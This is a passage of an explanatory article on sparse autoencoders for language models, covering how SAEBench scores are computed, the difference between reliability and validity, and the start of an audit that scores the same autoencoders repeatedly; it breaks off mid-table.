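# Are sparse autoencoder benchmarks reliable?

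## What sparse autoencoders are and why their quality is hard to measure

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that rewrites the internal activity of a larger network as a sum of a few learned directions, called features. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how neural networks compute their outputs, train SAEs on language models in the hope that each feature will stand for one thing the model represents, such as a topic, a language or a grammatical role. Several competing designs now exist, and hundreds of SAEs are free to download. A researcher with two SAEs for the same layer of the same model therefore has to judge which one has the better features.

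Can, Karvonen and colleagues (2024) admitted in *SAEBench*, which announced what has become the standard test suite for sparse autoencoders (SAEs), that "we don't know how to measure how good an SAE is." Researchers therefore use proxy metrics, which are scores that stand in for a quality they can't observe directly. Chanin (2026) notes in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* that SAE design advances through small comparisons, such as testing a new penalty or a changed activation function, and that later work builds on whichever variant won. If the proxies rank SAEs badly, researchers end up building on variants that were no better than the alternatives.

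### Activations and superposition

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each layer, it represents every token as a list of numbers called an activation vector. In Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google often used in sparse autoencoder research, this vector has 2,304 entries. Trying to interpret the vector one neuron at a time mostly fails. For example, *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes a neuron that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

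One explanation is superposition, in which the network represents more features than it has dimensions. Each feature gets a direction in the activation space, and the activation is the sum of the directions of the features present. A space of 2,304 dimensions has room for only 2,304 directions at right angles to one another, so if there are more features than that, some directions must overlap. A readout along one feature's direction then also picks up any overlapping feature that is active, which *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) calls interference. Superposition works as long as few features are active at once.

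*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) demonstrated superposition in small artificial networks but cautioned that it was "very unclear what to generalize to real networks." Researchers who use SAEs adopt the working assumption that superposition also occurs in real networks.

### How an SAE rewrites an activation

An SAE has two halves. The encoder takes an activation $x$ with $n$ entries and computes $m$ numbers, usually with $m$ much larger than $n$. The decoder turns those numbers back into an approximation of $x$:

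$$z = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_{j=1}^{m} z_j\, d_j$$

Each $z_j$ is the activation of one unit of the SAE, called a latent. When $z_j$ is above zero, the latent is active, or fires, and adds $z_j d_j$ to the reconstruction, where $d_j$ is the latent's decoder direction. Together, the $d_j$ form the SAE's dictionary. The function $\sigma$ sets most of the $z_j$ to zero, and SAE types differ mainly in how $\sigma$ does this.

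In the original design, training minimises the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$$

averaged over many activations. The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second adds up the latents' values and so pushes towards using few of them weakly, and the coefficient $\lambda$ sets the exchange rate between the two. No term refers to meaning. Whether the directions correspond to anything in the model is a hope about what this optimisation will turn up.

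A toy case makes the arithmetic concrete. Suppose a model has only two dimensions but three features: "red" with direction $(1, 0)$, "triangle" with direction $(0.6, 0.8)$ and "wooden" with direction $(-0.8, 0.6)$. On a text about a red triangle the model writes 2.25 units of red and 1.25 of triangle, which add up to the activation $x = (3, 1)$. Now take an SAE, call it A, whose dictionary contains exactly these three directions. Its encoder measures $x$ along each direction and subtracts 1:

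- red: $3 - 1 = 2$
- triangle: $2.6 - 1 = 1.6$
- wooden: $-1.8 - 1 = -2.8$, which $\sigma$ sets to 0

Two latents fire, and the reconstruction is $2\,(1, 0) + 1.6\,(0.6, 0.8) = (2.96, 1.28)$, with a squared error of 0.08. Interference appears here too. The raw readout along "red" is 3, although the model wrote only 2.25, because the triangle direction partly overlaps with the red direction.

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on activations from Gemma-2-2B. Each SAE had 73,728 latents, or 32 latents per activation dimension.

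### Sparsity, fidelity and the main types

Two numbers describe how well an SAE does its stated job. L0 is the average number of latents active on one input (two, for the single input above). Explained variance is the share of the activations' variance that the reconstruction captures:

$$\text{explained variance} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x - \mathbb{E}[x] \rVert_2^2}$$

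Explained variance is 0 for an SAE that always outputs the mean activation and 1 for an SAE that reconstructs every activation perfectly. If the toy model's activations had a mean of zero and a mean squared length of 10, and SAE A's squared error were always 0.08, its explained variance would be 1 − 0.08/10 = 0.992.

For a given training method and dictionary size, lowering L0 normally costs explained variance. Much of the work on SAE design has been an attempt to get a better bargain between the two, and it has produced the types that recur in the benchmark literature:

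- A ReLU SAE, the design that Bricken and colleagues used, sets negative encoder outputs to zero and leaves sparsity to the penalty in the loss.
- A TopK SAE, which Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, scaled up to GPT-4, keeps the $k$ largest encoder outputs on each input and zeroes the rest.
- A BatchTopK SAE, from Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024), in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, keeps the $B \times k$ largest outputs across a batch of $B$ inputs, so that some inputs get more than $k$ latents and others fewer.
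- A JumpReLU SAE, from Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, learns a separate threshold for each latent and zeroes any output below it.
- A Matryoshka SAE, from Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, trains nested dictionaries of increasing size, each of which has to reconstruct the activation without the latents outside it.

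These differences already complicate a fair comparison. A researcher sets the sparsity of a TopK or BatchTopK SAE directly, but for JumpReLU she has to search for a penalty that gives roughly the L0 she wants. Bussmann, Leask and Nanda complain that earlier work compared SAEs of significantly different sparsity as a result. After training, a single global threshold replaces BatchTopK's batch rule so that, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains, the latents active on one input do not depend on the rest of the batch. But the threshold comes from training data, so the L0 on different text may not equal $k$ and has to be measured.

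### Why low reconstruction error is not enough

The toy model shows why a researcher shouldn't judge one SAE better than another just because it reconstructs better at the same L0.

A second SAE, B, has one latent for "red triangle" instead of separate latents for "red" and "triangle". This latent points along $(3, 1)$ scaled to length one, or about $(0.95, 0.32)$. On the activation $(3, 1)$ it fires at 3.16 and rebuilds the input exactly. B has no error and one active latent, while A had an error of 0.08 and two active latents. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the training loss is 0.44 for A and 0.32 for B. Even with a perfect encoder, which would have returned exactly 2.25 and 1.25, A's loss would have been 0.35. B scores better on error, sparsity and training loss, even though A is the SAE whose latents match the model's features.

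B would do badly on a red circle unless it also had a latent for red circles, which a large dictionary has room for. Giving a combination its own latent is called feature composition, and Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues discuss it alongside two related distortions. In feature splitting, separate latents for commas, periods and question marks replace a general one for "punctuation mark". In feature absorption, the general latent remains but misses some cases. For example, a latent for female names stops firing on "Lily" because a specialised "Lily" latent fires instead. All three distortions reduce the number of active latents with little or no loss in reconstruction, and all three get worse as dictionaries grow.

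Gao and colleagues point out in a footnote that an infinitely wide SAE with one active latent per input could reconstruct perfectly by placing a latent at every point of the activation space. Such an SAE would be a lookup table, which they describe as "completely structure-less and uninteresting." They also warn against comparing reconstruction error across dictionaries of different sizes, since a larger dictionary makes low error easier to reach.

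Matryoshka SAEs reconstruct slightly worse than their rivals but score better on several tests of concept detection, which fits the worry that good reconstruction doesn't guarantee that an SAE has found the right features. This is weak evidence by itself, because those tests are also unvalidated proxies. Synthetic data gives cleaner evidence because its true features are known. On such data, Korznikov and colleagues found SAEs that explained about 71% of the variance but recovered less than a tenth of the true features.

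Reconstruction is still a useful measure, because an SAE that reconstructs poorly has left something out. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), the full paper on the test suite, describes the trade-off between sparsity and fidelity as necessary but not sufficient for judging an SAE, which seems right.

### Why there is no answer key

We could easily tell that A was better than B because the toy model came with a list of its features. No such list exists for a real language model. Its features, whatever they are, come from training, and the SAE is itself one of the main tools for finding them.

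Labelled text does not show which features a model uses. Gao and colleagues assembled 61 classification datasets, for properties such as sentiment and language, and checked whether any single latent could predict the label. But a label describes the text, and the model may represent a review's positivity with one direction, with five, or in some other way. Gao and colleagues concede that their method makes strong assumptions about which features are natural.

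A model may not have a true set of features for a sparse autoencoder to find. Bricken and colleagues ask whether models are fundamentally composed of features or whether features are only a convenient way to describe them afterwards. They leave the question open, though they lean slightly towards the first view because similar features turned up in different models. They also looked for an easily measured quantity that could be used the way test loss is used elsewhere in machine learning, and found nothing satisfactory.

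They could still say what a good decomposition would allow. People should be able to describe when each feature is active, and to describe the downstream effects of changing it in a way that is consistent with the first description. Together, the features should also account for a significant portion of what the layer does. An SAE could meet any one of these criteria and fail the others, so two researchers who disagree about which SAE is better may be weighting the criteria differently.

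### Reliability and validity

Feature quality in an SAE is what social scientists call a construct, a quantity that researchers cannot measure directly and must infer from things they can observe. Socioeconomic status and teacher effectiveness are also constructs. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) brought social scientists' methods for measuring constructs to computer science.

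Jacobs and Wallach borrow two questions from earlier work to assess any score for a construct: "can it be repeated?" and "is it right?" Reliability is the degree to which a score repeats when nothing relevant has changed. In one of their examples, a New York schoolteacher with over 26 years of experience received an effectiveness score of 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next, though his teaching is very unlikely to have changed that much. Validity is the degree to which a score measures what people take it to measure, and Jacobs and Wallach insist that it comes in degrees.

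*Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) ties the two to different kinds of error: random errors damage reliability, systematic errors damage validity. A simple model of a score $s$ makes the difference plain:

$$s = q + b + \varepsilon$$

Here $q$ is the true quality, $b$ a systematic error and $\varepsilon$ random noise that averages to zero. Averaging repeated scores of the same SAE reduces $\varepsilon$ but not $b$. A systematic error that is equal for two SAEs doesn't affect their ranking, because it cancels out when one score is subtracted from the other. An error that differs between them can change the ranking, as could happen if a score rose with L0 regardless of the quality of the features.

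A score can therefore be perfectly repeatable and still be wrong. Jacobs and Wallach give a real example from research by Obermeyer and colleagues on American hospitals. Some hospitals used software to select the patients with the greatest care needs for extra help, and the software used the cost of care as a proxy for need. But cost also depends on access to care, and Black patients had incurred much lower costs than white patients with comparable needs. In one such system, only 18% of the patients selected were Black. Running the software again on the same records would not have exposed the fault, because it would have produced the same numbers. SAE scores can fail in the same way. Chanin observes that an arbitrary but repeatable function of an SAE's latents would pass a test of repeatability.

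The hospital case also illustrates the difference between two kinds of validity. A score has construct validity if it captures the concept, here medical need, and criterion validity if it predicts some outcome that matters to the user. The cost score might have had excellent criterion validity for a finance department that wanted to forecast next year's spending. Some fields treat criterion validity as part of construct validity, and Jacobs and Wallach's nearest term is "predictive validity". The distinction matters for SAEs because a score might predict which SAE will help an engineer catch a misbehaving model without showing whether the latents match the model's own features, or the reverse.

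When there is no answer key, one standard way to argue for construct validity is to check that different measures of the construct agree (convergent validity) and that they do not also track unrelated things (discriminant validity). *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) applies this idea to mathematics benchmarks, whose scores should correlate if they all measure mathematical reasoning. But Jacobs and Wallach warn that agreement gives a false sense of security when the other measures have not been validated either, because measures with a shared flaw will also agree. For example, two SAE scores that both reward high L0 would appear to confirm each other.

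*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reports a review of 445 benchmarks for large language models by 29 experts. Only 53.4% of the benchmark articles offered evidence of construct validity, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. These percentages don't carry over to SAE benchmarks, which the review did not cover, but its distinction between the phenomenon of interest, the task that represents it and the metric that scores the task does. For an SAE, the phenomenon is feature quality, the task might be to detect positive reviews from a single latent, and the metric might be accuracy. However precisely researchers compute that accuracy, they still need to show that the task is related to feature quality.

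## How the standard benchmark scores are computed

SAEBench is a free software suite that runs a fixed set of tests on a sparse autoencoder (SAE) and gives one score for each test. Karvonen and colleagues built it because, in most papers on new SAE designs, researchers mainly checked whether reconstruction improved at a given L0. They think a range of scores describes an SAE better than any single score, and advise against combining the scores because any weighting would be arbitrary.

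Karvonen and colleagues wanted researchers to be able to run everything from one script in one to two hours per SAE. On a consumer graphics card, the full set takes about 110 minutes for an SAE with 16,000 latents, plus two and a half hours of one-off preparation. To save time, tests such as sparse probing, SCR and TPP work on stored activations, so the language model doesn't have to run again for each SAE. Karvonen and colleagues also required every score to be deterministic. A fixed random seed would be enough for that, but it wouldn't show how much the score would change under a different seed.

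In the version of their paper for the 2025 International Conference on Machine Learning, Karvonen and colleagues count eight metrics: loss recovered, sparse probing, absorption, autointerp, SCR, TPP, RAVEL and unlearning. The abstract of the first public version gives seven, though the list of contributions in that version has eight. RAVEL seems to account for the difference, because a chart caption that lists "all seven" leaves it out. The current software package, *SAE Bench*, adds sae-probes.

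Karvonen and colleagues also released more than 200 SAEs as baselines. These cover seven types: the five from the previous section, plus Gated SAEs, which compute separately whether a latent fires and how strongly, and P-anneal SAEs, which gradually change the form of the sparsity penalty during training. Each type comes in three dictionary sizes (about 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000 latents) and six target values of L0 from 20 to 640, for one layer of Gemma-2-2B and one layer of the much smaller Pythia-160M. That makes 252 combinations, which suggests that each was trained only once. All the SAEs were trained on the same 500 million tokens in the same order, so differences in score can't be due to differences in data, though they could still be due to luck in a single training run.

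Loss recovered is the simplest of the eight scores. The suite replaces the model's activations with the SAE's reconstructions and measures how much worse the model becomes at predicting the next token:

$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{H^* - H_0}{H_{\text{orig}} - H_0}$$

Here $H_{\text{orig}}$ is the model's normal prediction loss, $H^*$ is its loss when the reconstructions replace the activations, and $H_0$ is its loss when zeros replace them. For example, if these losses were 2.5, 2.7 and 10.5, the score would be (10.5 − 2.7)/(10.5 − 2.5) = 7.8/8 = 0.975.

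### Sparse probing and sae-probes

Sparse probing tests whether a few latents are enough to detect a concept that people have labelled. Karvonen and colleagues made 35 yes-or-no tasks out of five public datasets. The tasks include recognising a person's profession from a short biography, the product category or sentiment of an Amazon review, the language of a document, the programming language of a piece of code and the topic of a news article. Each task has 4,000 training texts and 1,000 test texts, cut to 128 tokens. For one task, say "is this person a nurse?", the suite does the following:

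1. It runs each text through the model and the SAE's encoder, and averages each latent's activation over the tokens of the text.
2. For each latent, it compares the average on nurses' biographies with the average on the others, and keeps the $k$ latents with the largest difference.
3. It trains a logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, on those $k$ numbers alone.
4. It measures the classifier's accuracy on the test texts.

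The suite uses $k$ of 1, 2 and 5, and the paper concentrates on $k = 1$. With a single latent, the classifier can only place a cut-off between nurses' biographies and the rest. A latent that fires weakly on every biography and strongly on nurses' biographies can therefore score as well as one that fires only on nurses' biographies. Chanin likewise notes that the score does not penalise latents for firing more than they should. Because activations are averaged over tokens, one strong response to the word "nurse" can also give the same average as a weak response throughout the text.

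As a baseline, Karvonen and colleagues trained the same classifier on single entries of the raw activation vector, which gave an accuracy of 0.65 on Gemma-2-2B. All their SAEs scored significantly higher, but the scores differed little across SAE types, dictionary sizes and sparsities.

The sae-probes version applies the same idea to 113 datasets and puts an L1 penalty on the classifier, which pushes its weights towards zero. The suite chooses the penalty's strength by cross-validation, trying several strengths and keeping the one that works best on training examples held back from the fit. Chanin contrasts the 113 tasks with the original's 5, but the original has 35 tasks from 5 source datasets, so the increase is about threefold. Besides accuracy, sae-probes reports AUC (the chance that the classifier ranks a random positive example above a random negative one) and F1, the harmonic mean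 of precision (how many of the classifier's "yes" answers are right) and recall (how many of the true cases it finds).

### Spurious Correlation Removal

SCR automates an earlier technique called SHIFT, in which a person removes a classifier's bias by inspecting an SAE's latents and switching off those that carry the bias. The test uses the biographies, labeled by profession and gender, and the Amazon reviews, labeled by product category and sentiment. Each dataset supplies four pairs of classes, such as professor and nurse.

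For that pair, the suite first trains a linear classifier, or probe, on male professors and female nurses only. Profession and gender coincide perfectly in this training set, so the probe picks up both. The suite then tests it on a balanced set that also contains female professors and male nurses, where any reliance on gender produces errors. Next, it trains another probe to predict gender and uses it to find the latents most responsible for the gender signal. It sets the top $N$ of these latents to zero and tests the biased probe again:

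$$\text{SCR} = \frac{A_{\text{abl}} - A_{\text{base}}}{A_{\text{oracle}} - A_{\text{base}}}$$

All three terms are accuracies at predicting profession. $A_{\text{base}}$ belongs to the biased probe before any change, $A_{\text{abl}}$ to the same probe after the latents are off, and $A_{\text{oracle}}$ to a probe trained directly on profession. Suppose they are 0.70, 0.80 and 0.95. Then

$$\text{SCR} = \frac{0.80 - 0.70}{0.95 - 0.70} = 0.4$$

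and switching off the latents has closed 40% of the gap. If those latents also carried information about profession, accuracy might fall to 0.65 instead, and SCR would be −0.2. The division magnifies small changes. In this example, ten extra correct answers out of 1,000 raise accuracy by 0.01 and SCR by 0.04. If the gap had been only 0.10, the same ten answers would have raised SCR by 0.10.

Switching off a latent changes the activation in a simple way. An activation is the SAE's reconstruction plus an error $e$, so $x = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_j z_j d_j + e$. In SCR and TPP, the suite zeroes the chosen set of latents $L$, decodes, and adds the original error back, which gives

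$$x' = x - \sum_{j \in L} z_j\, d_j$$

In the toy example from the previous section, the activation for a red triangle was $(3, 1)$, and SAE A had a "red" latent that fired at 2 along $(1, 0)$. Switching it off leaves $(1, 1)$, which still contains the whole triangle and 0.25 units of red. SAE B had a single latent for "red triangle". Switching that off leaves $(0, 0)$, so B can't remove the colour without removing the shape. A probe for triangles would still work after A's edit but fail after B's, even though B had the better reconstruction. SCR should expose this kind of fault, and its design is sound in principle.

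Any gender information in the error $e$ stays in $x'$ no matter which latents the suite switches off, so an SAE that reconstructs badly may score lower for that reason alone.

For a linear probe with weights $w$, latent $j$ adds exactly $z_j\,(w \cdot d_j)$ to the probe's output. Karvonen and colleagues choose latents by probe attribution, which is based on this contribution. They report that both human and automated judges found the chosen latents interpretable and well aligned with the target concepts. Chanin describes a different rule, under which SCR takes the latents whose mean activation differs most between, say, men's and women's biographies. The two rules can select different latents, because a latent that fires mostly on women's biographies has a large difference in activation but zero attribution if its direction $d_j$ is at right angles to $w$.

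The sources also differ on the standard $N$. Karvonen and colleagues tried values from 5 to 500 and gave their main results at 20, a number that a person could inspect by hand. Comparisons between SAE types were similar from 5 to 50 but not at 500. Chanin treats 10 as the standard setting. The choice of $N$ matters when comparing figures between papers. For one of Google's public Gemma Scope SAEs, Chanin measured an average SCR of 0.174 at top-10 and 0.263 at top-20.

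By default, the probes train for 20 passes over 4,000 texts, with a batch size of 16 and an L1 penalty of 0.001. Chanin warns that the batch size and the penalty both affect the score.

### Targeted Probe Perturbation

TPP checks whether each class in a dataset has latents of its own. It works on any dataset with several classes, whereas SCR needs data in which two labels can be made to coincide. Karvonen and colleagues use five professions (accountant, architect, attorney, dentist and filmmaker) and five Amazon product categories. The probe settings and the range of $N$ are the same as for SCR.

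The suite trains one probe per class to separate that class from a random mix of the others. For each class $i$, it selects the $N$ latents that push most strongly towards the class and switches them off. It then measures the accuracy of every probe, including those for the other classes. If $A_j$ is the normal accuracy of the probe for class $j$, and $A_{i,j}$ its accuracy after the latents for class $i$ are off, the score is

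$$\text{TPP} = \operatorname*{mean}_{i = j}\,(A_j - A_{i,j}) \;-\; \operatorname*{mean}_{i \neq j}\,(A_j - A_{i,j})$$

TPP is the average drop for the targeted probe minus the average drop for the other probes. Karvonen and colleagues write each drop with its sign reversed, as $A_{i,j} - A_j$, which would make a successful SAE's score negative. They treat a high score as good, so this must be a notation error.

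With three classes and invented results, the drops in accuracy might be, in percentage points:

| Latents switched off for | Accountant probe | Attorney probe | Dentist probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accountant | 10 | 3 | 1 |
| Attorney | 4 | 14 | 1 |
| Dentist | 1 | 2 | 12 |

The diagonal averages 12 points and the other six cells average 2, so TPP is 10 points, or 0.10. Most of the off-diagonal effect is between accountants and attorneys. The SAE may have mixed up the two professions, or the model may really have a feature for office work that both share, but TPP penalises the SAE in either case.

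Unlike SCR, TPP has no denominator, so its size depends heavily on $N$. On the Gemma Scope SAE mentioned above, Chanin found an average TPP of 0.025 at top-10 and 0.345 at top-500.

In the SAEBench paper, Karvonen and colleagues trained SAEs on the language model Pythia-1B and on a copy of it with random weights. The SAEs for the trained model did better on most scores, as expected, but those for the random model had higher TPP. Karvonen and colleagues caution against taking this as evidence that TPP is a bad test, because probes on a random model start from a lower accuracy and the two sets of scores may not be comparable. However, this does not explain why the random model's TPP was higher rather than lower. A probe that starts with lower accuracy has less to lose, which should reduce TPP, though a weak probe may also be easier to disrupt.

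### Autointerp

Autointerp tests whether a short description of a latent is enough to predict when it fires. The suite picks 1,000 latents at random from those that fire at all and collects their activations on 2 million tokens of text. It then prompts a language model (GPT-4o mini) to describe each latent based on passages where it fires, with the relevant tokens highlighted. Some of these passages have the highest activations, and the suite samples others with probability proportional to activation.

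A language model then judges 14 new passages without highlighting: two with the highest activations, two from the weighted sampling and ten chosen at random. Using only the description of the latent, it predicts which passages the latent fires on. The latent's score is the share of correct judgements, and the SAE's score is the average over the sampled latents.

With this mix of passages, a judge can score well above zero without using the description. If the latent fires on none of the ten random passages, a judge that always answers "no" is right on 10 of 14, or 71%. An autointerp score of 0.84 is therefore less impressive than it looks. Other methods of scoring descriptions can give different results.

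A high score means that people could understand when a latent fires. The test never changes the model's activations, so it doesn't show whether the model uses the latent's direction for anything.

### RAVEL

RAVEL changes the model's activations to test whether editing the latents can alter one fact about an entity and leave the others alone. For example, a successful edit would make the model place Paris in Japan but still give French as the city's language. In SAEBench, the entities are cities, with their country, continent and language, and Nobel Prize winners, with their country of birth, field and gender. SAEBench keeps the 500 entities and 90 prompt templates on which the model's own answers are most accurate.

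To make the model treat Paris as a city in Japan, the suite encodes the last token of "Paris" and the last token of "Tokyo". It copies the values of certain latents from Tokyo to Paris, decodes the result and puts it back into the model, which then completes the prompt. A mask selects the latents to copy. The suite trains this mask on 7,000 examples and tests it on 3,000 others. In half of the training examples the answer should change, and in the other half it should stay the same. SCR and TPP limit the number of latents to $N$, but the published RAVEL settings include no such limit.

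The cause score measures how often the targeted fact changes as intended, and the isolation score how often the other facts stay the same. The main result, called disentanglement, is their average:

$$\text{RAVEL} = \frac{\text{cause} + \text{isolation}}{2}$$

Chanin's description of the test defines the last two terms differently. He uses "disentangle" for the preservation of other facts and "isolation" for the combination of that with cause. But his numbers fit the formula above. For one SAE he reports 0.676 for cause, 0.736 for isolation and 0.706 for disentanglement, which is the average of the other two.

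With this kind of average, a useless edit can score about 0.5. Suppose an SAE reconstructs perfectly and the mask copies nothing. No fact changes, so cause is 0, isolation is about 1 and the score is about 0.5. If the mask copies everything, every fact about Paris changes to the one for Tokyo, so cause is about 1, isolation is about 0 and the score is again about 0.5. The useful part of the scale therefore starts near 0.5 for an SAE that reconstructs well. Karvonen and colleagues give 0.87 as a practical upper limit, which they reached by learning both the mask and the directions to edit instead of using an SAE's latents.

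The suite leaves out the reconstruction error when it computes the RAVEL score, because adding the error back often lowered the score by about 0.02. This may be because the error still contains information about the original city. Without the error, a poor reconstruction can itself disturb the model's answers, so the score partly depends on reconstruction quality.

### Absorption and unlearning

The absorption score measures how much feature absorption occurs in a spelling task. For each letter, the suite trains a probe on the model's activations to recognise tokens that start with that letter, and treats the probe's direction as the true feature. It then finds the SAE's main latents for the letter and compares their contribution along this direction with the contribution of all other latents. If the main "starts with L" latent contributes 1 unit on the token "Lily" and a "Lily" latent contributes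 3, absorption on that token is 3/4. The suite averages this fraction over the tokens that the probe classifies correctly, and reports one minus the average so that higher is better.

The unlearning score measures whether an SAE can remove knowledge of hazardous biology from the model. The suite selects latents that fire often on biology papers and rarely on Wikipedia text, and forces them to negative values whenever they fire. It tries 16 combinations of settings and discards those that push accuracy on unrelated exam questions below 99%. The result is the lowest accuracy on the biology questions among the remaining combinations. The test is narrow because Gemma-2-2B performed well enough on only one of the available question sets. Chanin left absorption out of his audit because it diagnoses one particular fault, and unlearning because it requires chat models while the other tests use base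 models.

### Which part of the SAE each score reads

Some scores depend on both the encoder and the decoder, and others on the encoder alone.

| Score | Part of the SAE | What it assumes about good features |
|---|---|---|
| Loss recovered | Encoder and decoder | Together they keep what the model needs to predict the next token |
| Sparse probing, sae-probes | Encoder | One or a few latents match a concept that people have labelled |
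| Autointerp | Encoder | A short description predicts when a latent fires |
| SCR | Encoder and decoder | A few latents hold all of one concept and nothing of another |
| TPP | Encoder and decoder | Each class has its own small group of latents |
| RAVEL | Encoder and decoder | Each fact about an entity has its own latents |
| Absorption | Encoder and decoder | A general latent fires in every case that it covers |
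| Unlearning | Encoder and decoder | Latents for a topic rarely fire on other text |

The entries for SCR and TPP need some justification, because the sources conflict. Chanin writes that TPP trains its probes "on the SAE latents". If so, switching off a latent would set one of the probe's inputs to zero without involving the decoder, so shuffling the decoder shouldn't affect the score. But when Chanin shuffled an SAE's decoder directions among its latents, the SAE's SCR and TPP scores fell to about zero, while both probing scores and autointerp hardly moved.

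The probes in both TPP and SCR almost certainly read model activations, which resolves the conflict. For TPP, Karvonen and colleagues state in the SAEBench paper that they "train probes on the model activations", and their online guide to the suite has the same wording. They are less explicit about SCR, but they describe removing the unwanted correlation from the SAE's output. In both tests they also add the reconstruction error back, which only makes sense if the probe reads a vector in the model's activation space. The shuffled-decoder result is therefore what one would expect. Chanin's description appears to be a wording mistake and doesn't cast doubt on his measurements.

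Sparse probing, sae-probes and autointerp never use an SAE's dictionary of decoder directions, so they can't detect when it is wrong. This is a problem for anyone who thinks of those directions as the SAE's features.

Most of the scores also depend on only a small fraction of the SAE's latents. Sparse probing uses at most five latents for each of 35 tasks, so it covers at most 175 latents, or less than 0.3% of an SAE with 65,000. Autointerp samples about 1.5% of the latents in an SAE of that size. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that the tests with labelled concepts cover only a fraction of each SAE's latents, and they attribute some of the noise in the results to the small number of concepts.

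### What SAEBench concluded, and on what grounds

Karvonen and colleagues conclude that gains on proxy metrics, by which they mean sparsity and reconstruction, "do not reliably translate to better practical performance." Their evidence for practical performance is mostly the other SAEBench scores, which are also proxies. They established that the scores rank SAEs differently, but we can't tell from that disagreement alone which ranking is right. At an L0 below 100, for instance, BatchTopK SAEs had the best loss recovered and Matryoshka SAEs came fifth of seven, yet Matryoshka SAEs did best on several other scores. Gated SAEs beat P-anneal SAEs on loss recovered but did worse on absorption.

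No single level of sparsity was best for every test. A low L0 often improved autointerp results, while a high L0 improved results for reconstruction, absorption, RAVEL and TPP. SCR and sparse probing scores tended to peak in between. TPP scores were consistently better at L0 values above 400, well outside the range that researchers normally use. SCR scores did not follow this pattern, although SCR is closely related to TPP. Karvonen and colleagues therefore recommend comparing SAE designs at several L0 values between 20 and 200, so that a difference in sparsity is not mistaken for a better design.

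In the best-known result, Karvonen and colleagues found that Matryoshka SAEs were the best type on five of the eight metrics: absorption, RAVEL, sparse probing, SCR and TPP. They put the advantage at 30–40% on SCR and absorption. Matryoshka SAEs were also the only type whose disentanglement improved as dictionaries grew.

This finding comes from SAEs with 65,000 latents on one layer of Gemma-2-2B, mostly at an L0 between 40 and 200. Above an L0 of 200, Matryoshka SAEs were often no better than the others. Their advantage on SCR did not appear on Pythia-160M, perhaps because such a small model represents professions and demographics only weakly. In their online guide, Karvonen and colleagues say that the gains may shrink or vanish with smaller dictionaries, and they describe Matryoshka SAEs as only "near best" on sparse probing.

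The five metrics are not five independent confirmations. Sparse probing, SCR and TPP share two datasets, the biographies and the Amazon reviews. A good absorption score is also roughly what one would expect from the Matryoshka design, because its inner dictionaries have to work without the more specialised latents. It confirms that the design works as intended on the spelling task, but not that its features are better overall. The case for Matryoshka SAEs also relies on SCR and TPP, which Chanin, a co-author of SAEBench, now recommends avoiding. Without them, the remaining evidence is absorption, RAVEL and a slight advantage, if any, in sparse probing.

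An earlier SAEBench result shows how easily a ranking can change. In the December 2024 trial release, ReLU SAEs appeared to suffer less from absorption than newer types. After improving how they trained the ReLU SAEs, Karvonen and colleagues found that these had the most absorption of all. They traced the earlier result to a training defect that had left many latents dead, meaning that they never fired.

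## Scoring the same autoencoder twice

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) that gets the same SAEBench score twice with the same random seed may still have an unreliable score. The seed determines arbitrary choices, such as which latents autointerp samples, so a different seed could produce a different score. Researchers can measure how much of the score is due to chance only by scoring the same SAE several times with different evaluation seeds.

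### Chanin's audit of SAEBench

David Chanin, a researcher at Decode Research and University College London, scored the same autoencoder twice in May 2026 as part of an audit of six SAEBench scores: sparse probing, sae-probes, SCR, TPP, autointerp and RAVEL. He co-authored SAEBench, so he had no obvious motive to make it look bad.

He starts from five properties that a good score should have. It should follow true quality wherever researchers can compute it, go up as an SAE trains, change little with the seed, separate SAEs by much more than its own noise, and rank SAEs in the same order under settings that are supposed to be interchangeable. No single set of SAEs allows a test of all five, so the audit has three parts:

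- Chanin scores the same SAE under several evaluation seeds, so that any spread in the results is noise.
- He trains SAEs on a language model, scores them at many points during training, and checks whether the scores improve and whether they tell one SAE from another.
- He trains SAEs on synthetic data with known features, and checks whether the SAEs that recovered the features better also score higher.

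Besides absorption and unlearning, he left out AxBench, a benchmark for steering language models, because it is not specific to SAEs. Several of the six tests began as standalone benchmarks, and he audited only SAEBench's versions of them. Autointerp and RAVEL need real language, so he couldn't check them on synthetic data. The training experiments use only one language model, Gemma-2-2B.

### Five runs of each SAE

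For the first part, Chanin scored four public SAEs five times each, without storing activations, so that no run could reuse data from an earlier one. Two are Gemma Scope SAEs for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, with about 65,000 and 16,000 latents. The other two are for GPT-2 small and Llama-3.1-8B and have about 32,000 latents each. RAVEL ran only on the Gemma SAEs, because SAEBench has no RAVEL data for the other models. The runs took about 40 hours on one data-centre graphics card, plus about $30 in fees for the language model that autointerp uses.

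These are the results for the larger Gemma SAE. The coefficient of variation is the standard deviation divided by the mean.

| Score | Mean | Standard deviation | Coefficient of variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| sae-probes, k = 5 | 0.800 | 0.002 | 0.2% |
| Sparse probing, k = 5 | 0.852 | 0.003 | 0.3% |
| Sparse probing, k = 1 | 0.722 | 0.009 | 1.2% |
| RAVEL, disentanglement | 0.706 | 0.001 | 0.2% |
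| RAVEL, cause | 0.676 | 0.019 | 2.8% |
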